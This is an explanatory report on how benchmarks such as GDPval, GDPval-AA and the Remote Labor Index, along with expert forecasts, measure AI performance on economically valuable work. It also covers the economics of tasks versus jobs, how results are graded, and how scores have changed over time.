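# How benchmarks and expert forecasts track AI progress on economically valuable work

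## Tasks, jobs and economic value: what is being measured

Benchmarks and expert forecasts are the two main kinds of evidence about how much paid work artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how soon it will do more. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. An expert forecast is an estimate, usually a date, quantity or probability, of what AI will be able to do or what will then happen to the economy.

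A benchmark score describes how a model did on the tasks in the test. Neither benchmarks nor expert forecasts measure the economy. Going from a score to a claim about employment or growth takes several more steps, and the first is from tasks to jobs.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labor economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as a reconciled bank statement or a draft contract. *Tasks At Work*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, reviews the standard model built on this idea. Each industry needs many tasks done, and firms can assign each one to workers of different skill levels or to capital, meaning machines and software. They choose whichever option costs least, so where labor is cheap enough, people keep doing tasks that machines could do.

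Technology can make workers better at tasks they already do, improve existing machines, move tasks from workers to machines, or create new tasks. These four changes affect the demand for labor differently, so knowing that AI can do a task is not enough to tell whether anyone's job will shrink.

For the United States, the usual source of task lists is O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Its current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles, with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. O*NET OnLine's entry for one large occupation, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, lists 28 tasks. Most are typical bookkeeping work, such as reconciling bank records, preparing payroll and matching order forms with invoices. Others are answering the telephone and taking cash to the bank, and one task statement still mentions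 typewriters.

Economists use such lists to build exposure ratings, which are task-by-task judgments of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. The lists are convenient for this but coarse. They assign the same tasks to everyone with the same job title, but according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, some clerks keep an entire organization's books and others handle a few specific kinds of entry. The lists can also be out of date, as the typewriters suggest.

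### Why doing the tasks is not doing the job

An AI system that could do each of those 28 tasks separately, when given the right files, would still not be doing the clerk's whole job. The clerk also has to notice that an invoice is missing, ask the supplier for it, and remember next month that this supplier is always late. In O*NET OnLine survey data, 86% of respondents in the occupation use the telephone every day and 66% report constant contact with other people.

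Tasks also depend on each other. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one bad component spoils the product, as a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten steps, each done correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, the whole job is done correctly only about 60% of the time. In the model, a worker who hands some tasks to a machine spends more time on the rest, which become more valuable, so labor income can rise under partial automation. The paper concludes that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure ratings that add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

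The same interdependence can also have the opposite effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI drafts the report, the data scientist has to check it. If AI also fetches the data and runs the analysis, the data scientist still checks only the report. Each step added to the chain saves a separate check or some manual work, but makes an error in the end product somewhat more likely. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation, because AI is already doing the steps on either side.

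Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by matching exposure ratings to records of which tasks people use AI for. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work in those where the exposed steps were scattered. One weakness is that a language model had to supply the order of tasks, which O*NET does not record, but they also tested the predictions on business processes that practitioners had documented in order. The results are evidence about where people use AI, not about what happened to employment. Taken with the O-ring argument, they mean that a count of the tasks AI can do may overstate or understate AI's effect on an occupation.

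In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from a job. Garicano's Silicon Continent essay, *The task is not the job*, contrasts bookkeeping clerks with accountants. The clerk's job is a weak bundle because a firm can easily hand recording transactions and reconciling ledgers to software. The accountant's job is a strong bundle because interpreting tax law for a particular client, signing the audit and carrying the legal exposure are hard to separate. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. About a decade later, the United States had 1.6 million of them, and official projections showed the occupation growing.

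Garicano names three things that hold a bundle of tasks together: customers whose needs are unpredictable, tasks that make a worker better at neighboring tasks, and outcomes where it is hard to tell who contributed what. Radiology is a common example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance says the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, because the job includes talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases.

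These examples fit the theory well, but it is easier to call a bundle strong after the occupation has survived. Most of that survival also came before AI could carry out long pieces of office work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that direct evidence on how AI is changing the mix of tasks within real projects is still limited.

### From exams to paid work

For most of their history, AI benchmarks had little to do with jobs. ImageNet, which became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s, requires a system to label photographs. MMLU, released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. Tests like these are cheap to run and easy to grade because every question has an answer key.

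These benchmarks also became saturated, meaning that top scores are now so near the ceiling that the tests no longer separate better models from worse. Most models did poorly on MMLU when it appeared, but by late 2024 the leading ones were close to perfect scores, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best systems at or above the human level on both ImageNet and MMLU. The same report notes that test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores, and cites a review of nine benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

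Even a sound exam score is hard to translate into economic terms, because accountants aren't paid to answer multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes a progression from exams to applied problems such as fixing software bugs (SWE-bench), and then to SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software projects with real payouts. The next step was GDPval, in which models produce the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and slides that professionals in 44 occupations produce. The Remote Labor Index, built from completed freelance projects, and APEX-Agents, with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, also test models on professional work.

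The move to paid work made the tests more relevant but harder to grade, since a slide deck has no answer key. The tests still cover tasks rather than whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed these last three and found that in all of them the model gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits one set of results. It can't question a client or revise a draft after feedback, and it doesn't have to consider the company's wider policies and strategy. They expect better scores to go with real usefulness, but they read a high score as a sign that workers could delegate such tasks, not that AI could replace the workers. Workers would then spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

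### Three questions in a chain

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions. They argue that debates about AI and the economy often run three questions together:

1. Will AI become able to do, or help with, a large amount of economically valuable work?
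2. If it does, what will happen to growth, productivity, employment and inequality?
3. Given the answers and the uncertainty around them, what should governments do?

Benchmarks help answer the first question. So do expert surveys about when AI will be able to do some task, since an answer such as "by 2030" is still a statement about ability. Neither settles the second question, even if every score and date is right, and economic theory doesn't settle it in advance either. Karger and colleagues note that standard models leave the short-run effect of rapid technical change on employment undetermined, partly because automating some tasks often makes others more valuable, and that powerful technologies can take decades to show up in national statistics. They also found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes was over the second question. The third question depends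 on the other two.

Respondents to their survey considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The instructions defined these scenarios by capability, not adoption, because regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems could delay its use. A capability counted as achieved only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Benchmarks that credit a model for one good attempt use a less demanding standard.

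### Capability, adoption and effect: a bookkeeper

Karger and colleagues' second question covers both whether firms use AI and what changes when they do. A bookkeeper at a small building firm, for example, might enter supplier invoices, match them to purchase orders and reconcile the bank account each month.

Capability is what AI could do with this work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Benchek, Bennett and colleagues tested nine leading models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. In July 2026 the best model met 56.4% of the graders' criteria on average. Reliability was much lower. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and none passed more than 21.5% at least once in eight. The choice of score matters a great deal here because a bookkeeper who gets half the entries right is of little use. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026),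 a test on records of cryptocurrency transactions, models rarely got quantities or amounts wrong. Their remaining errors were of judgment, such as picking the wrong account.

Suppose that a later model does all of this reliably, but the owner of the building firm has not bought the software or connected it to the firm's accounts, and nobody has decided who is responsible for a wrong entry. Capability has risen, but adoption and economic effect at the firm are still zero. Passing a test doesn't settle who is responsible, and *Crypto Accounting Bench* warns that a pass does not authorize a model to post entries to a firm's live books unsupervised.

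A year later the owner licenses the tool and the bookkeeper uses it to match invoices. A survey of businesses would now count the firm as an AI user. Its output, payroll and headcount may be unchanged, with the bookkeeper spending the saved hours checking the tool's work or chasing late payments. An economic effect appears only when the firm makes a further change, such as taking on more projects with the same office staff or leaving the post empty when the bookkeeper retires. Demirer and colleagues make a similar distinction between a short run, in which firms fit AI into existing jobs, and a long run, in which they redesign jobs and wages adjust.

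The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation as a whole will shrink by about 6%, from 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 to 1,446,800 in 2035, and attributes the decline to software that lets fewer people do the same work. That is a loss of roughly 8,600 jobs a year. The bureau also expects about 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupation, so employers could reduce the number of jobs by this much without dismissing anyone.

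Such delays are also the best argument for benchmarks. Adoption and growth figures are lagging indicators, as *GDPval* (2025) points out, while a capability test can give results before a technology is widely used. OpenAI notes that the internet and smartphones each took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread adoption. Benchmarks do provide early warning of economic effects, but they don't show when those effects will occur.

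### How to read a forecast

The average economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Slow progress would not show that the forecast was wrong, since it left a 38.6% chance of that outcome. Probabilities can be checked only across many forecasts, by seeing whether, for example, about 60% of the events given a 60% probability happen.

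Surveys usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all answers are sorted, because a few extreme answers barely change it. For example, half of bookkeeping clerks earned more than $50,670 in May 2025 and half earned less. A percentile range shows the spread around the median. A tenth of clerks earned less than $36,000 and a tenth earned more than $74,550, so the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers the other 80%.

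In forecasts, such a range may show one person's uncertainty, with a 10% chance that the outcome falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. Or it may show the spread of many people's best guesses, which measures disagreement. Forecasters can agree closely on a best guess while each is very unsure of it.

It also matters whether a forecast is conditional on a stated scenario or unconditional, reflecting all uncertainty, including how fast AI will progress. Suppose an economist sees an 80% chance of ordinary AI progress with 2% annual economic growth and a 20% chance of rapid progress with 4% growth. The probability-weighted average is 2.4%, but the median is 2%, the same as if the economist had ruled out rapid progress.

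## GDPval: office tasks graded against professionals' work

In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, a model receives a written request, often with files, and produces a finished piece of office work. An experienced member of the same occupation then compares the result with one that a professional made for the same request, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

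### How OpenAI chose the tasks

OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The shares listed in *GDPval* range from 13.8% for real estate to 5.4% for information and total about three-quarters of GDP.

In each sector, the researchers picked the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail trade, where they picked four. They had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, label each O*NET task for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include software developers, lawyers, editors and concierges, earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Registered nurses also qualified, although GDPval can test only the nursing tasks that produce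 a file.

Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, any reference files, and the finished product that serves as the human benchmark. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, partly to check that a colleague could complete it with the information given. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 total. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the launch scores come from these 220. Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

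### One task: a stage plot for a touring band

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one public task in full. In this task, from the audio and video technician occupation, the model must act as a touring band's sound technician and draw a stage plot, the diagram that shows each venue how to set up before the band arrives. The plot must be a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom.

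The band has five members. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces, so the signal from each vocal microphone must be split between the earpieces and the venue's main sound system. Both also want their voices in a floor monitor, a loudspeaker that faces the performer. The drummer also sings but has no earpieces, and needs a microphone and a monitor at the ten o'clock position that carries both singers' voices. The guitarist doesn't sing and needs only a monitor with the guitar in it. The bass player wants a microphone for talking to the audience and a monitor with a little extra bass. Their accordion and acoustic guitar each need a DI box to connect to the sound system.

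The bass player stands at stage right and the guitarist at stage left, each in front of their amplifier, with the singers between them. The stage plot must show every amplifier, DI box, signal split, microphone, monitor and drum kit as an icon, and label each member's microphone and monitor. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs go side by side at the top, with the monitors numbered counterclockwise from stage right. The plot can leave out other instrument and drum microphones, because each venue decides on those.

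A grader can check most of this directly, for example by counting the DI boxes. Some of it takes trade knowledge, such as knowing that stage right is the performers' right and so is on the left of this page. OpenAI also wants graders to consider whether the plot is clear and looks professional, which is a matter of judgment.

### Grading and scores

For the launch results, each model did each public task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version. Graders explained their choices in writing, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect. *GDPval* notes that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

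Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. CoinGeek reported a rate of 38.8% for GPT-5, and the older GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. They also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude 48% on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. The plain-text tasks come from a different mix of occupations, so the format may not be the cause of the lower rate.

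Some of the early failures were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt that made the model convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. More reasoning effort added as much as 6 points. Since the same model can gain this much, small differences between models may reflect elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance.

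The top score then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A later conference poster for *GDPval* lists an unnamed top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard one. This is another reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

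These may be the last official win-or-tie rates against professionals. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, instead gives ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which ranks models against each other.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

If a model's work is as good as a professional's, graders should prefer each equally often. Without ties, the model would then win 50% of comparisons. With ties, its win-or-tie rate at parity is higher than 50%. For example, if graders prefer the model in 40% of comparisons, the professional in 40% and neither in 20%, the model's win-or-tie rate is 60%. A win-or-tie rate near 50% therefore means rough parity, with the model probably a little behind.

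GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's version in about 15% of comparisons. This is good evidence that, given a clear request and the right files, the model usually produces work that experienced people rate at least as highly as a colleague's. The score does not measure how much of a job AI can do, because GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, specialized company software or talking to other people. The public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that *GDPval* counts, or 14%.

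The rate also doesn't measure how much of the model's work is good enough to use, since a usable report can lose to a better one and a poor report can tie with another poor one. To find out how bad the losses were, the researchers showed a second group of experts the GPT-5 results that had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

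GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated cases were typical, about 18% of its output was unfit for use and nearly 2% was dangerous. A newer model loses much less often, but its win-or-tie rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining losses are.

### Time and cost once someone checks the work

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts on these tasks. These figures compare the model's running time and fee with the professional's hours and wages, and exclude the time people spend checking the result.

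*GDPval* also contains a more realistic calculation. Someone tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time

The researchers had no direct measure of acceptance, so they used the model's win rate, which they define as the share of results that graders rated better than the professional's. But their 39.0% figure for GPT-5 probably includes ties, because it is almost identical to the model's 38.8% rate of wins and ties combined.

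A professional took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional and 474 times cheaper, which works out at about 4.5 minutes and 76 cents per task. The expected time is then:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. The expected cost is $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper. Nearly all the apparent advantage disappears because someone spends almost two hours checking each result and redoes six tasks out of ten.

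| Model | Win rate used as acceptance rate | Speed gain, model alone | Speed gain, one try | Cost gain, one try | Speed gain, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.90x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.18x | 1.39x |

A figure below 1 means using the model wastes time or money. At GPT-5's running time, trying a model saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 28% of tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was far below that.

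The last column assumes that the person keeps asking the model until a result is good enough, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. This favors the model if it fails the same tasks every time, because each extra attempt then only adds another review. The researchers think their formula underestimates the model in another way, since people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

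The formula can also estimate how much time higher scores would save. With GPT-5's running and review times but an acceptance rate of 84.9%, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, 2.3 times faster than a professional working alone. If every result were acceptable, the work would be only about 3.6 times faster, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Beyond that point, faster checking would save more time than improving the model's work.

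Some of the formula's assumptions make AI look worse than it is. A person might repair a poor draft instead of starting again, and firms also spend time reviewing work done by people. Other assumptions favor AI. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad result, and it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. If one result in 50 contained an error that would cost $5,000, and reviewers missed half of these errors, the expected loss would be $50 per task, almost as much as the $54 that GPT-5 saves.

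### The automated grader

Experts can take about 2,000 hours to grade a single model, because they make nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks and each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader receives the request, the reference files, both versions of the work and a rubric (a checklist of requirements) that experts wrote for the task, then picks the better version.

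To test the automated grader, the researchers scored each verdict 1 if it favored the model, 0 if it favored the professional and 0.5 if it was a tie. They measured agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 66% between the automated grader and experts, and 71% between one expert and another.

The gap of 5 points is larger than it looks, because a grader choosing at random would reach 50%. Experts did 21 points better than chance and the automated grader 16. Its agreement with experts was lower when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that need internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human graders, and automated judging failed on the freelance projects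 of the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval-AA: models ranked by models

Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks without human graders. Each model does every task once in the same scaffold, the software that gives it a command line and a web browser. A panel of AI models then compares pairs of results, and the company converts the outcomes into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

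In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' table with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

These ratings do not compare models with people. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v2.1, sets its scale by fixing one DeepSeek model at 1,600. A rating of 1,866 therefore shows that a model's work beats that of most other models, but not whether it beats a professional's. The previous version used professionals' work to set the scale, according to an encyclopedia entry, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

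Ranking models against each other keeps scores from hitting a ceiling. GPT-5.5 already matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons, which leaves its successors little room to show improvement on that measure. On GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models against each other, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494, so the newer model should win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

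It is less clear what the AI judges reward. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did better than Sol on other work-related tests, scoring 69% against 60% on a benchmark of business workflows and 59% against 40% on command-line tasks. On AA-Briefcase, the company's other test of office work, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse. The drop on GDPval-AA may therefore reflect how the files looked more than what was in them. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA separately and does not count it in its main index of model ability.

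### Complete instructions and aging tasks

A common objection to GDPval is that its requests are too complete. The stage plot request lists what every musician needs, whereas a technician on tour would have to find this out. OpenAI's researchers partly answer this objection by reporting that expert graders judged 89% of the public tasks to be about as clear and detailed as real instructions, and 8% to be underspecified.

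*GDPval* acknowledges that working out what to do is often a large part of a job. To test how GPT-5 handles this, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data or how to format the result. *GDPval* reports that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers plan more interactive versions of the test.

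The tasks also go out of date. Some require the web, such as those that ask the model to find and download music. If a source has since disappeared, a new model faces a harder task than the professional did in 2025. If a task asks for a judgment about events that were still in the future, a new model with web access can look up what happened. The public requests may also have entered the training data of later models. The first problem would lower new scores and the other two would raise them, so comparisons between models tested a year apart are less exact than they appear. OpenAI could check for this with the 1,100 tasks it has not published. Its researchers list the small number of tasks and the cost of grading among the benchmark's limitations, but they don't list this problem.

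## The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects done from start to finish

In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), AI agents attempt whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings, and human graders decide whether a client would accept the result. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the benchmark in October 2025.

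GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in about 85% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the RLI's projects. The RLI's projects usually take longer than GDPval's office tasks, and many involve video, sound or 3D models, often in several files that have to match.

### Where the projects come from

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. About 85% of the final 240 projects came from these freelancers. Most of the others are digital work that the researchers found online and got permission to use.

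Each project has a written brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The researchers published ten projects and keep the other 230 private so they don't end up in training data.

The professionals also reported their prices and hours. The projects are worth $143,991 in total. The median price is $200 and the mean is $633. The median time is 11.5 hours and the mean is 28.9. A few very large projects pull the means up. The most expensive cost $22,500, and the longest took 450 hours. Most prices are what a client paid, but some are the professional's own estimate of a fair price.

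In one project, the client supplies an official floor plan of an apartment, photographs and some measurements. The designer must produce three versions of the bathroom, each with a wall-hung toilet in a specified place, and show each version from at least three viewpoints. The client also wants six furniture layouts. For the best layout, the designer adds plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The client expects the 3D source files as well as the pictures.

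### What the benchmark leaves out

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that is physical (such as local photography), involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), or needs a team. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that graders could not view in a web browser, such as desktop software.

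Leaving out client contact and teamwork probably makes AI look better than it would on remote work as a whole. The RLI also excludes content writing and related categories, which makes AI look worse. The researchers dropped these categories because AI could already do many of the projects in them, so including them would have revealed little about further progress. An automation rate of 41% on the RLI could therefore overstate or understate the share of remote work that AI can do.

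Mazeika and colleagues call the benchmark highly representative of remote knowledge work. The evidence is good for project length, since the average matches that of 275 Upwork jobs done by a random sample of freelancers. It is weaker for the mix of work, because Mazeika and colleagues compared the RLI with Upwork's list of categories rather than the number of jobs in each. They note that software makes up a larger share of actual jobs than of the RLI.

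### How the graders decide

A grader reads the brief, looks at the professional's version and then inspects the AI's. There are three possible verdicts:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as the second verdict, and the AI's work is also better overall.

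Three graders judge each project by majority vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which version is the AI's. They are trained to recognize typical AI mistakes, but also to forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

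Individual graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI work failed. Two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran more informative checks. They re-examined every project that graders had accepted, and two of them regraded work from 50 random projects and found no wrong rejections. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a wrong-rejection rate as high as 5.8%, which is more than the best agent's score at the time. Re-examining every accepted project was practical only because there were so few. The researchers expect graders to need more time, and to agree less often, as AI work improves.

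### Automation rate, Elo score and dollars earned

Like GDPval-AA, the RLI has an Elo score. Graders compare two AI versions of a project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The score can therefore show progress even on projects that every agent fails. The professionals' work has a fixed score of 1,000.

Dollars earned is the total price of the projects that an agent completed. The launch results show how much the choice of measure matters:

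| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo | Dollars earned | Share of total dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 | 0.1% |

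GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. Every agent earned a smaller share of the total pay than its share of projects completed, because the projects it completed paid less than average. Manus's six projects paid an average of $287 each, less than half the mean for all projects.

The share of projects completed and the share of money earned could also differ greatly at higher scores. An agent that completed 99 projects, or 41.3% of the total, would earn 14% of the money if those projects averaged the median price of $200. The $22,500 project accounts for 16% of the money but 0.4% of the projects.

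Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects. For each project, they take the professional's price or the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. The calculation assumes that the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed on which project, and it leaves out the time spent checking the work.

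### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The best score rose slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The July result is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the same score. The Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reproduces the top of the leaderboard as of November 10. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Gemini Argon 4 with 17.1%. The industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026),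 in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, attributes the 41.3% to comparisons that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2 the day before.

Some reports from July give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* newsletter and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That score covers only 218 of the 240 projects, 35 of which passed, because US restrictions cut off access to the model before testers could run the rest. The final score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240, so about three of the remaining 22 projects passed.

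The ranges in the table treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work. For Fable 5.2, the standard error is:

√(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The 95% margin is about twice that, or plus or minus 6 points. It allows for luck in which projects ended up in the test, but not for bias in how the researchers chose them. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 48 projects, far too many to put down to chance, while Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one.

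Published scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public projects. Seeing all ten in training could have raised a model's score by at most about 4 percentage points.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months. That rate matches the first year's scores, and the trend doesn't depend on one exceptional model, since the second-best score rose from 2.1% to 21.3%, doubling on average in a little under four months. But the trend cannot continue for long, because at this pace the top score would rise from 41.3% to the maximum of 100% in less than four months. Hinchcliffe also warns against extending it to 2030. The score also doesn't measure what clients buy, although OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting.

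### Which projects succeed and which fail

In 2025, agents did best on sound and images. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated vocals from accompaniment, and combined voice-overs with music. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween advertisements with a client's recipe photographs and a discount code. Agents also succeeded at writing reports, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts.

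To find out why the rest failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' comments from about 400 evaluations. Some pieces of work had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of AI work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client asked for 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Files that were empty or would not open |
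| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looked different from each viewpoint |

A freelancer would notice many of these mistakes by watching the video or opening the file. The researchers attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking it requires looking, listening or trying something out, as in architecture and game development.

By July 2026 the failures were often harder to spot. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone replacing the original emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier AI models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the ring unprofessional.

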